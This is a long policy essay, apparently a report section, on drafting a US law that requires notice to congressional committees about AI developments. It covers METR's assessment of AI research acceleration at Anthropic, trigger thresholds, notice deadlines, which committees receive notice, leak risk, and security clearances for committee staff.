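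The best outside evidence on whether Anthropic has reached that pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR's list of the material they saw, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

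METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, does not explain the change.

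Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. A committee that received only the published version would, like the public, have METR's conclusion and know roughly what was missing, but would have to take a good deal on trust.

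### What Anthropic's experience means for the wording

Anthropic's own statements changed quickly. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a statement that a higher figure was "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by mid-July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

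On 2 November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

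A statute that required notice only once acceleration had been observed would therefore not have applied to Anthropic on 10 November, by the company's own account. Observation is a poor basis for notice because, according to the filings, much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Anthropic admits it did not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. By the time the benchmark scores of new models show a faster trend, the research that produced those models is finished.

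Even "expect" may be too strict. A duty that began when Anthropic expected to meet the threshold might have begun in November. A duty that began when Anthropic considered it plausible would have begun by August, on the evidence of the private report. Three months is a long time when the subject is the speed of research, and a notice commits nobody to any action, so the lower standard seems right. A drafter could write:

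> A frontier developer shall notify the congressional intelligence committees when it observes, expects or considers it plausible that AI is causing its models' general capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The sentence has to specify what is doubling, because different measures of the same company give very different results. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains part of the reason in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). An AI model's capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the pace of overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these two inputs equally,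 the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra then adjusts for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and arrives at about ten times.

| Measure | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own capability index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| The same index, under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
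| The estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| Anthropic staff's informal estimates of how much internal models speed up their work | About 12 times | Cotra |

A law that applied when AI "doubles the speed of research" could thus have applied to Anthropic long ago or not yet, depending on which row its lawyers used. Output is no better a measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an earlier account, reported that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but few people would conclude that the company's models were improving eight times as fast.

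Whether a developer's progress counts as acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while the Associated Press described the same result as a doubling since a year ago. If a statute compared each year with the one before, a developer that doubled its pace in 2026 and held it in 2027 would show no acceleration in 2027. A fixed baseline period avoids this, but a new company will have no record from that period and will need another comparison, perhaps with the progress of the leading developers.

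Full automation of research would be a worse threshold than a test based on pace. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because it left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. According to the safety document for Mythos 5.2, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. A day later, Anthropic announced that it had met the test based on pace. A statute that used only the replacement test might not yet have required notice.

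A developer can get around even a well-worded threshold by not measuring, by choosing whichever method gives the lowest number, or by leaving the analysis to an outside evaluator so that the developer itself reaches no conclusion. The statute should require developers to make estimates at regular intervals, using a method filed in advance, and should count conclusions reached by anyone the developer has given internal data. It should also tie "expects" to evidence. A forecast that a developer uses to plan its next model, or includes in a filing for investors, should count as an expectation, whatever its executives say they privately believe.

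### Keeping a threshold up to date

Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, which makes it attractive as a threshold, but the compute needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a model as capable as one at the original threshold would need one-ninth of the compute at the low estimate and 1/3,600 at the high one. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by letting it run for longer on each problem, which does not add to its training compute.

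Barnett is discussing limits on AI development, where an outdated threshold lets someone build a dangerous model. In a notification law, an outdated threshold would mean only that Congress is not told, which is less serious but harder to notice. For example, METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so a compute threshold would have measured the wrong thing.

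Congress cannot amend a statute every few months, so it has to let someone else update the details. The safest approach is to list the subjects in the statute, such as codebreaking, cyberattack, biological weapons and AI research acceleration, and delegate only the tests that show when a developer has reached a given level of capability. An official could then replace an outdated benchmark but could not drop a subject from the list.

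Sharing this task with Congress has a precedent. Under 50 U.S.C. 3094(d), an intelligence agency may spend certain funds that Congress did not appropriate only on activities it reports under agreed procedures. The intelligence committees and either the Director of National Intelligence or the Secretary of Defense must jointly agree on these procedures, which identify the types of activity allowed and the circumstances that require advance notice. The agency cannot spend the money without them, so it has a strong reason to reach agreement.

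An AI statute would need a similar incentive, because the procedures that Congress expected after the 1980 reforms apparently never appeared. It could set strict default tests that apply until Congress and the executive branch agree on better ones. If the executive branch found the defaults burdensome, it would have a reason to negotiate.

Requiring joint agreement carries some legal risk if the tests bind private companies. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision, and a developer could argue that a committee's power to block new tests is a similar veto. A more cautious version would let the responsible official strengthen a test immediately but require 60 days' notice to the committees before weakening one, which would give Congress time to pass a law if it objected.

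A statute could avoid the updating problem by adopting each developer's own safety thresholds. This would have worked for Anthropic in November. But the version of Anthropic's policy that Cotra describes took effect only in July, and a developer can rewrite its policy at any time. If crossing a threshold required a report to Congress, the developer would have a reason to raise it. Self-declared thresholds are useful as an additional trigger if developers must also report changes to them.

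### Who should give notice

The President should be required to give notice of requests, because some may come from the White House and an agency head cannot certify what happened there. For briefings, the head of the receiving agency is better placed to know what the company disclosed and when. But that person will not know what the company told other agencies, and may prefer that the committees not learn how the agency plans to use the information.

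The draft makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for the quarterly list because that office can combine information from different agencies. The drawback is that Jay Clayton, the current director, also leads the administration's AI task force, so the person responsible for keeping the companies cooperative would also report on what they disclosed. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety "almost certainly" contributed to the choice of Clayton. The director also does not run the Commerce Department, so the statute would have to require CAISI to submit its entries.

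If a developer crosses a threshold and does not tell the government, only the developer can report it. Anthropic announced its determination in a securities filing because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A developer with no plans to sell shares might have told nobody. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, has urged Congress to subpoena the full METR report, but a subpoena would work only for documents Congress already knows exist.

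Still, a developer should not be the only source. The two versions of Anthropic's August report were probably both defensible, but readers of the public one would have been more confident that the factor was below two. The statute should require the developer to give the committees whatever version it gave an agency or evaluator.

For briefings and requests, the strongest arrangement is separate reports from the agency head and the developer. The developer's report could be a single page giving the date, the people present, the subject and anything the official asked for. An inspector general could compare it with the agency's account. If an official considers a remark casual but the company takes it as an instruction, the two reports will show the difference.

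Matching finds omissions only when one side reports. In the encryption case the government and the companies both wanted secrecy, and by VandeHei's account the secret held for months. If both had agreed to file nothing, matching would have found no discrepancy. Separate reporting makes such an agreement riskier, since each side must trust the other to stay silent, but only penalties or a whistleblower would deal with it directly.

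### Too many notices, and companies that stop talking

Broad triggers could produce more notices than the committees can usefully read. An agency might report every product demonstration to avoid criticism for leaving something out, or to hide a serious briefing among trivial ones. To prevent this, significant briefings, requests and threshold crossings would each require a separate notice, while routine contacts would appear only in the quarterly list. Committee staff could use the list to check whether the agency was interpreting "significant" too narrowly. Requiring a two-sentence explanation of why each notice matters would discourage trivial notices.

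A more serious objection is that developers will stop volunteering information. Much of what agencies learn about unreleased models comes from companies that had no obligation to speak. If each conversation triggered a report to Congress, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to say less, because a rival could benefit from a leak or a hostile member could use the notice to demand documents. The committees would then receive accurate reports, but the meetings they described would contain less and less information.

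The fear of leaks is reasonable. Anthropic redacted details of its research from a report it had invited because it thought they could help competitors. But it let METR see those details, apparently because it controlled what METR could publish. This suggests that developers care more about who eventually sees the information than about whether a record exists. However, this is only one company, and nobody has tested how developers would respond to notices to Congress.

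A drafter could borrow from METR's terms and let the developer omit from the first notice technical details that would help a rival reproduce its work, as long as it marked each gap and described what was missing. The committees would decide whether they needed more. The statute could also provide that giving notice does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, as Congress did for companies sharing cyber threat information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

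Developers also have reasons to brief the government. According to VandeHei, all three companies in the encryption episode welcomed the NSA's public warning and specific guidance, even though the warning came sooner than they expected. A company that finds a flaw in widely used encryption cannot fix every affected system by itself, and it would not want to explain later why it warned nobody.

The threshold trigger reduces the chilling effect the most. If only briefings led to notice, a developer could keep Congress uninformed by not briefing the agencies. If it must report crossing a threshold to the committees whether or not it briefs an agency, it gains very little by avoiding the NSA. The risk remains for subjects that no threshold covers, which might have included the encryption research in early 2026, before anyone expected such fast progress.

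## Setting the deadline and choosing the recipients

Once a trigger starts the duty to notify, the statute has to set how long the agency has to send the notice and who in Congress receives it. A drafter should settle the two together, because an agency will probably accept a short deadline more readily if few people see the notice.

### Deadlines already in the law

Congress has set many deadlines for national security notices, and the usual one for a single military event is 48 hours. In the table, "defence committees" means the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

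| Subject | Deadline | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | Before it begins, or "in a timely fashion" if the President gives no prior notice | Intelligence committees, or at first the Gang of Eight |
| Sensitive military operations, such as killing or capturing a named person (10 U.S.C. 130f) | 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
| Sensitive military cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395) | 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
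| Use of a cyber weapon (10 U.S.C. 396) | 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
| Attacks or hostilities involving US forces (50 U.S.C. 1543a) | 48 hours afterwards | Defence and foreign affairs committees |
| Certain presidential directives | 7 days after the President issues or amends them | Intelligence committees and defence appropriations subcommittees |
| Significant intelligence activities (Directive 112) | 14 days after the agency decides to report | Intelligence committees |
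| Counterterrorism operations (10 U.S.C. 485) | Monthly | Defence committees |
| All offensive and significant defensive military cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 484) | Quarterly | Defence committees |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Yearly | Intelligence committees |

The history of section 130f in the U.S. Code is encouraging for anyone who wants a firm deadline. In 2013 Congress required notice "promptly" after an operation, and in 2016 it added "no later than 48 hours". It has never managed to add a similar limit to "timely" in the covert-action rules. One likely reason is that section 130f requires notice only after the operation, when Congress can no longer stop it. Notice of an AI briefing would also come afterwards, so the executive may resist a firm deadline less than it did for covert action.

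Section 395 of the U.S. Code is closer in subject but still narrow. It covers operations against a foreign country or terrorist group that US forces are not openly fighting, and usually only if officials rate a risk such as detection or political retaliation as medium or high. An agency that only learns of a new way to break into networks does not have to report it under this section.

When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Directive 112 gives an agency 14 days to report an activity, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the 14 days run from the agency's "final determination" that it should report. An agency that takes three months to decide therefore has about three and a half months in total.

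The U.S. Code requires the President to send certain directives, with any classified annex, to the intelligence committees within seven days. If NSPM-11 is one of those directives, the committees should have had the memorandum and its annex by 12 June 2026.

### Two proposals for firmer deadlines

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses changes to section 3093 as a way to help convince rival states that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper suggests that stronger congressional oversight of secret operations would make such a promise more believable. Congress could replace "a timely fashion" with a fixed period, end the President's option to keep restricting access to a finding after 180 days, and extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action plausibly amounts to a use of force.

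Section 3093 allows 48 hours for putting a finding in writing, which Patell and Guest mistake for a deadline to tell Congress. Their error makes the current law look stricter than it is, so a fixed deadline is needed more than they suggest. A drafter who adopts their second change should delete only the option to renew the restriction, because deleting the whole 180-day provision would remove the only date on which the President must reconsider that restriction.

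Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, make a more detailed proposal on notifying legislatures about cyber weapons that can start an operation without a person approving each attack. A government would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying the weapon and who was in command, and had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, but not include the underlying classified evidence.

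Officials could satisfy this rule with an empty summary, so Malik and colleagues would let the oversight body question the technical staff who reviewed the deployment, in closed session. Members could ask whether a reviewer had read the authorisation record and which harms the reviewer had considered. Keeping a false account consistent through several rounds of questions is harder than signing a false summary. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea, and that earlier research predicts legislators will wait for complaints rather than do such laborious checking. They hope a dated notice will give members something specific to ask about.

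Section 3092 entitles the intelligence committees to information about intelligence activities, but it does not mention questioning the people who produced that information. An AI statute could let members question the analysts responsible for checking a developer's claim, which would quickly show whether anyone had checked it.

Malik and colleagues also compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. All except India's have some legal access to classified material and can meet in closed session, but the laws that grant this access often exclude particular operations:

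- Australia's committee may not review any particular operation, whether past, present or proposed.
- Britain's may consider one only if the committee and the Prime Minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing operation, so the head of the government can block scrutiny of the government.
- France's may not see ongoing operations or the instructions behind them.
- Germany's oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units.

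Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive their proposed notice today, and only for operations under intelligence law. But they are too pessimistic about US military reporting, because they overlook the 48-hour rules in sections 395 and 396 when they write that Congress learns of each quarter's cyber activity in a single briefing.

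They prefer a Canadian rule as a model for reform. A Canadian minister can postpone a review of an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and allow the review once the activity ends. An AI statute should be stricter and end any postponement on a fixed date, because the NSA might use a new codebreaking method for decades.

### How quickly a notice goes out of date

A drafter can estimate how much a delay matters from how fast AI models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

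If Congress receives a description of the best models after a delay of *D* months, the time horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(*D*/3.6) by then. For example, a delay of 180 days is about 5.9 months, or 1.64 doublings, so the time horizon would be about 3.1 times as long.

| Delay | Time horizon, as a multiple of the one reported |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 1.01 |
| 72 hours | 1.02 |
| 7 days | 1.05 |
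| 14 days | 1.09 |
| 30 days | 1.21 |
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 180 days | 3.1 |
| 1 year | 10 |

If an agency learned in January that the best model could handle ten-hour tasks and reported this a year later, the best model by then would handle tasks of about a hundred hours. If the agency sent a quarterly list instead, the oldest entries would be about three and a half months old when the list arrived, and the length of task the best model could handle would have nearly doubled.

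These multiples depend on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the growth over 180 days between about 2.8 and 3.5 times. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error cancels out of the table if it affects old and new models equally, but it would not cancel if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

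The larger uncertainty is whether time horizons measure what Congress needs to know. Progress is clearest on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam's comparison is the better guide to practical ability, the table overstates how quickly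 a notice goes out of date.

The table can mislead in the other direction for a discovery. A weakness in encryption goes from unknown to known in a day rather than getting 21 percent worse over 30 days, and its urgency depends on what people do about it. METR's figures also come from public models, while many AI briefings concern models that developers have not released.

The yardstick is therefore useful for deciding how often to update a notice or review a restriction, but it is little help in setting the first deadline, which should depend on how fast the government acts. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted nineteen days, so under a 30-day deadline it could have ended before Congress heard of it.

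### A short first notice, then an assessment

A single deadline cannot serve both purposes. If it is short, the agency has to describe a technical claim before anyone has checked it, and if it is long, Congress learns too late to influence the government's response. A statute can avoid this by asking for the bare facts first:

> The head of the agency shall notify the congressional intelligence committees in writing within 48 hours after a senior official learns of information covered by this Act, and no later than 7 days after any of the agency's personnel receive it. The notice shall state the date, the developer, the subject, who else has the information, and anything an official has asked the developer to do.

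An agency can state these facts without knowing whether the developer is right. The second limit prevents the problem in Directive 112, because the agency cannot delay the notice by putting off a decision about its importance. Malik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own proposal. A duty that begins with an internal finding is easy to avoid by never making the finding, so they would count the deadline from when the government authorises the weapon.

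Information reported within 72 hours would be almost as current as information reported within 48. The extra day would help an agency that is briefed on a Friday afternoon, but 48 hours is probably better because the Pentagon already works to that limit and would find it hard to argue that the deadline is impractical.

The agency would then have to send a fuller assessment within 30 days of the first notice. The assessment would cover how far the agency had confirmed the claim, what the information meant for government and private systems, and what the agency planned to do. A 14-day deadline would match Directive 112, but that period covers only reporting after an agency has made its decision, and checking a new mathematical attack may take longer. If the agency had not finished after 30 days, it would have to send what it had and note what was missing.

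After that, the agency would send an update within 7 days of a significant change, such as a confirmed result, a request to the developer, or a decision to tell another government. In the encryption case, the committees would have received separate notices of the faster progress, the request to pause, and the confirmed weaknesses. The quarterly list would include all open matters, even those that had not changed.

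The military statutes contain a small precedent for notice in stages. If details of a sensitive operation leak, sections 130f and 395 require the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees immediately, orally if necessary, and to follow an oral notice with a written one within 48 hours. An AI statute could allow the same sequence in an emergency.

### How a matter falls between committees

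The law that determines which committees receive notice developed around kinds of government operation. The defence committees receive notice of operations under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces. The intelligence committees receive notice of work under Title 50, which covers most intelligence work.

The same weakness in encryption could fall under Title 50 or Title 10, depending on who uses it and why. If the NSA uses it to read a foreign ministry's messages, the work is intelligence under Title 50. If Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, uses it to break into a foreign army's network, the operation will usually fall under Title 10. The defence committees would hear within 48 hours if the operation met the definition of "sensitive", and otherwise at the next quarterly briefing. If CAISI studies the weakness to advise companies, neither set of rules clearly applies,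 and the commerce and science committees that oversee CAISI may hear nothing.

In 2018, Congress moved some activity towards Title 10 by declaring secret military operations in cyberspace to be traditional military activities, which the definition of covert action excludes. The Congressional Research Service says Congress did this partly to free the Pentagon from the heavier oversight of covert action. Section 394 of Title 10 requires the quarterly briefing to cover these operations and keeps the separate reporting under section 395.

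Preparatory work is especially easy to miss. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2009 House report that criticised the Pentagon for calling intelligence gathering "preparation" for military operations that might never happen. As a result, the intelligence committees often did not examine it, and the defence committees could not be expected to look outside their jurisdiction. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argued that section 395 would not change oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten that section's definition of a sensitive operation, so the argument may no longer fully hold.

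AI briefings come even earlier than preparatory work, when the agency may not yet know whether it will use the information for spying, military operations or defence. If the recipients depended on the eventual use, notice would be delayed until the agency had decided.

### Who should receive the notice

The full intelligence committees should receive every notice, but they cannot oversee these briefings alone. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the armed services committees share responsibility for it. The intelligence committees reserve seats for members of some other committees, but not for members of the committees that oversee CAISI.

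A reasonable compromise is to copy the notice to a few leaders of other committees. If a defence agency received the information, the chair and senior minority member of each armed services committee would get a copy. If CAISI received it, or if civilian organisations might need to act, those holding the same posts on the Senate commerce committee and the House science committee would get one. In the encryption case, where the companies told both the NSA and CAISI, this would have added eight people. Each notice should list its recipients, so that no committee wrongly assumes another is handling the matter.

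Section 1543a of the U.S. Code already requires reports of hostilities to go to both the defence and foreign affairs committees. Under the 1991 law on missing service members, agencies gave information to the intelligence committees, according to the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. Those committees then had to share it with any other committee or member who asked, under rules that protected classified material. That suited information about missing soldiers, but it is too open for an unpatched weakness in encryption.

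The statute should also override the Pentagon's narrower reporting channel for some of its most secret programmes, known as waived special access programmes. The Secretary of Defense may inform only the chair, the senior minority member and two staff members of each defence and intelligence committee about these programmes. Patell and Guest suggest barring such limited reporting for weapons derived from AI. Without a similar bar for AI briefings, the Pentagon could place a developer's disclosure inside such a programme and keep it from nearly everyone on the committees.

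### Leaks and the Gang of Eight

The executive will object that each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. This was a serious concern for the encryption findings. If foreign intelligence services had learned only that a developer had found a weakness in widely used encryption, they would have known that the problem was worth attacking, and most network owners would not yet have had any advice on how to respond.

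The added risk of a leak depends on how many people already know. Suppose 400 people at the companies and agencies know about a discovery. Notifying the Gang of Eight would raise that number by 2 percent, while notifying the roughly forty members of the intelligence committees and eight other committee leaders would raise it by about 12 percent. If everyone were equally likely to leak, the wider notice would be riskier, but most of the risk would still come from people outside Congress.

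According to VandeHei, the encryption secret did not leak for months, although at least three companies and two government bodies knew some or all of it. This is weak evidence that members of Congress could keep such a secret, because outsiders do not know whether any member knew it.

The statute can reduce the risk without excluding the committees. Sections 130f and 395 require the defence committees to maintain procedures to protect the information they receive, and an AI statute could impose the same duty on every recipient. Section 3093 requires the President to prepare a written plan in case a type of covert activity becomes public. A similar plan for AI briefings would help, because a leak about encryption would leave officials only hours to tell network owners what to do.

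It is still reasonable to limit notice of the most sensitive briefings to the Gang of Eight for a short period. The eight would receive the first notice within 48 hours, with written reasons for the restriction, and the other members of the intelligence committees would be told that a restricted notice existed. The restriction would end after 30 days and could not be renewed. The full committees and the other committee leaders would then receive both the first notice and the assessment, which would be due that same day.

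If the eight had received a first notice about the encryption research on 1 July, the full committees would have learned of it by 31 July, about two months before Anthropic reportedly paused the work. The 180-day rule would have let the President keep it from the committees until late December or later.

Some information will still be dangerous after 30 days. The agency could then withhold the details that would let someone reproduce an attack, but not the fact that the attack exists, which systems it affects or what the government has asked the developer to do. The statute should also say that an update on the same discovery does not start a new 30-day period. Otherwise an agency could keep the full committees uninformed by sending the eight members a minor update every month.

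## Giving members cleared staff and technical evidence

A notice that arrives within 48 hours is of little use to members who cannot judge whether the developer's claim is plausible. Members normally rely on staff to judge this, but many of their staff are not allowed to read the notice.

### Who may read a classified notice

Members need no security clearance, but their staff need both a clearance at the right level and a "need to know" the particular information. Much sensitive intelligence also carries the label Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). RAND explains that this designation lets people with Top Secret clearance read specific material held in restricted groups called compartments, and is not a higher level of clearance.

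Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides whether a staff member needs to know something. According to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, congressional rules leave the decision to the congressional office, while the executive branch leaves it to the agency that produced the information. The agency has the stronger position in practice because it holds the documents and runs the briefing. It could put an AI briefing in a new compartment and admit no congressional staff.

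Each chamber also restricts its own staff. The table combines the current rules in the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) with POGO's primer and a change reported in First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021).

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared aides in a member's own office | Two | Two, or three for senators on certain committees |
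| SCI access for those aides | None | One aide per senator |
| Personal adviser for each intelligence committee member, with SCI access | No | Yes |
| Interim clearances for staff | No | No |
| Who decides which committee posts need clearance | Committee chair | Committee chair |

The Senate gives a third cleared aide to members of the armed services, foreign relations and homeland security committees and of two appropriations subcommittees, but not to members of the commerce committee, which oversees CAISI. In the House, a specialist who splits their time between a committee and a member's office counts as personal staff, and so cannot have SCI access.

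In April 2019, 637 Senate staff held active clearances and 284 of them had SCI access, according to POGO. The number with SCI access has probably risen since the 2021 change. POGO found no public count for the House or for individual committees, and the Senate figures do not show how many cleared staff could interpret a test of an AI model.

### The Rockefeller letter

After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to listen to international communications of people in the United States without court orders. Only a small group of congressional leaders received briefings on the programme. One was Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had become the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003.

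On 17 July 2003, the day of the briefing, Senator Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" (Media Matters, 2006). Shrader's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* quotes Rockefeller as writing, "I am neither a technician nor an attorney." Security restrictions prevented the senator from consulting staff or counsel, so Rockefeller felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities".

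Rockefeller had a specific suspicion. emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) notes that his letter compared the programme to a data-mining project the Senate was then trying to defund. A technical aide could have asked how the two systems differed, and a lawyer could have checked whether the funding ban would apply to the programme.

UPI (2005) reported that Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, while Bush was publicly defending the programme. By then the President and senior advisers were suggesting that Congress had fully vetted it through briefings, so they were using a briefing that a member could not evaluate as evidence that Congress had been consulted.

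The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had deep concerns, according to The Washington Times (2005). The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of restricted briefings also argue that members can take their worries to the President or use the budget to stop a programme. Rockefeller did write to the Vice President. Using the budget would have been much harder, because he would have had to persuade colleagues to cut a programme without describing it. Roberts may have been right that Rockefeller could have pressed harder, but Rockefeller would still have had no engineer to consult.

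The case comes from one side of a political dispute, but the problem is general. The Congressional Research Service warns that when very few outsiders have access to a secret activity, they may overlook essential details or accept premises that would not survive wider scrutiny.

### Why AI makes this harder

Many of Rockefeller's questions were about what the NSA was already doing and whether the law allowed it. Members who receive an AI notice may have to judge what a current model can do, how fast research is moving and what future models will be able to do.

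Test results are easy to misread. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 20 percent of its attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, it has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. An agency could truthfully report that the model "broke in" or that it "failed four times out of five". Testing a dangerous model only a few times can also make it look safe. A model with a true success rate of 25 percent would fail all ten attempts about 6 percent of the time. A member needs someone who will ask how many attempts there were, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on.

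Research speed is even harder to estimate because, as the figures for Anthropic show, the result depends heavily on the measure used. A member who heard only one figure might not realise this.

Nobody can verify a forecast about the next model when the notice arrives, but staff can compare the developer's earlier forecasts with what happened. That requires people who stay long enough to remember those forecasts. House members can generally serve only about eight years on the intelligence committee, which the Congressional Research Service says may hinder deep expertise. Experience also goes out of date quickly in this field, so a committee needs specialists who have worked with recent models.

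### How long a new specialist waits

A committee that hires a specialist without a clearance may wait five to eight months before that person can read classified material. The best official figure comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) of the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. In the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took 148 days from start to finish. That was down from 220 days two quarters earlier but about twice the 75-day target.

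Other figures are higher. In February, a witness from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, testified that a Top Secret clearance took more than 200 days, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (2026). ClearanceJobs later reported an average of 243 days for defence contractors, including 126 days for the decision after the investigation. This average includes the slowest cases, so it is not directly comparable with the official 148 days. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also reported significant reliability problems in the clearance data, and POGO found no public figures for congressional staff.

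If a committee applied for a clearance when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, a 148-day wait would end on 31 May and a 243-day wait on 3 September. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizon would multiply by about 2.5 during the shorter wait and by more than 4.5 during the longer one.

The government can speed up clearances when it chooses to. In January 2025 the President gave listed White House staff immediate interim Top Secret clearances with SCI access for up to six months, according to PolicyRisk's *President Speeds Up Security Clearances for White House Staff*. Congress has also passed a law to speed up clearances for presidential candidates' transition teams, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* explains. An AI statute could hold the executive to its own target by requiring a clearance decision within 75 days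 for a short list of congressional specialists. Interim access would also require Congress to change its own practice.

Even with a deadline, the executive could still refuse a clearance to an awkward critic. A bill in the current Congress would help a little. Executive branch employees have the right to hear the reasons for a denial and to respond, and the bill would extend that right to "individuals", according to congress.wiki's *Stopping Executive Clearance Unfair Revocation Efforts Act* (2026).

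### Who could help members

The simplest option is to guarantee a minimum number of cleared specialists:

> Each committee that receives notices under this Act may designate two employees with expertise in AI, one chosen by the chair and one by the senior minority member. The executive branch shall treat designated employees who hold the required clearance as having a need to know the contents of every notice sent to their committee.

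The second sentence settles the dispute over need to know and stops an agency from using a new compartment to exclude staff. The rule would cover twelve people if the notices go to the two intelligence committees, the two armed services committees, the Senate commerce committee and the House science committee. When the President restricts a notice to the Gang of Eight, the four specialists on the intelligence committees should still be able to read it. Otherwise the leaders would be in the position Rockefeller described.

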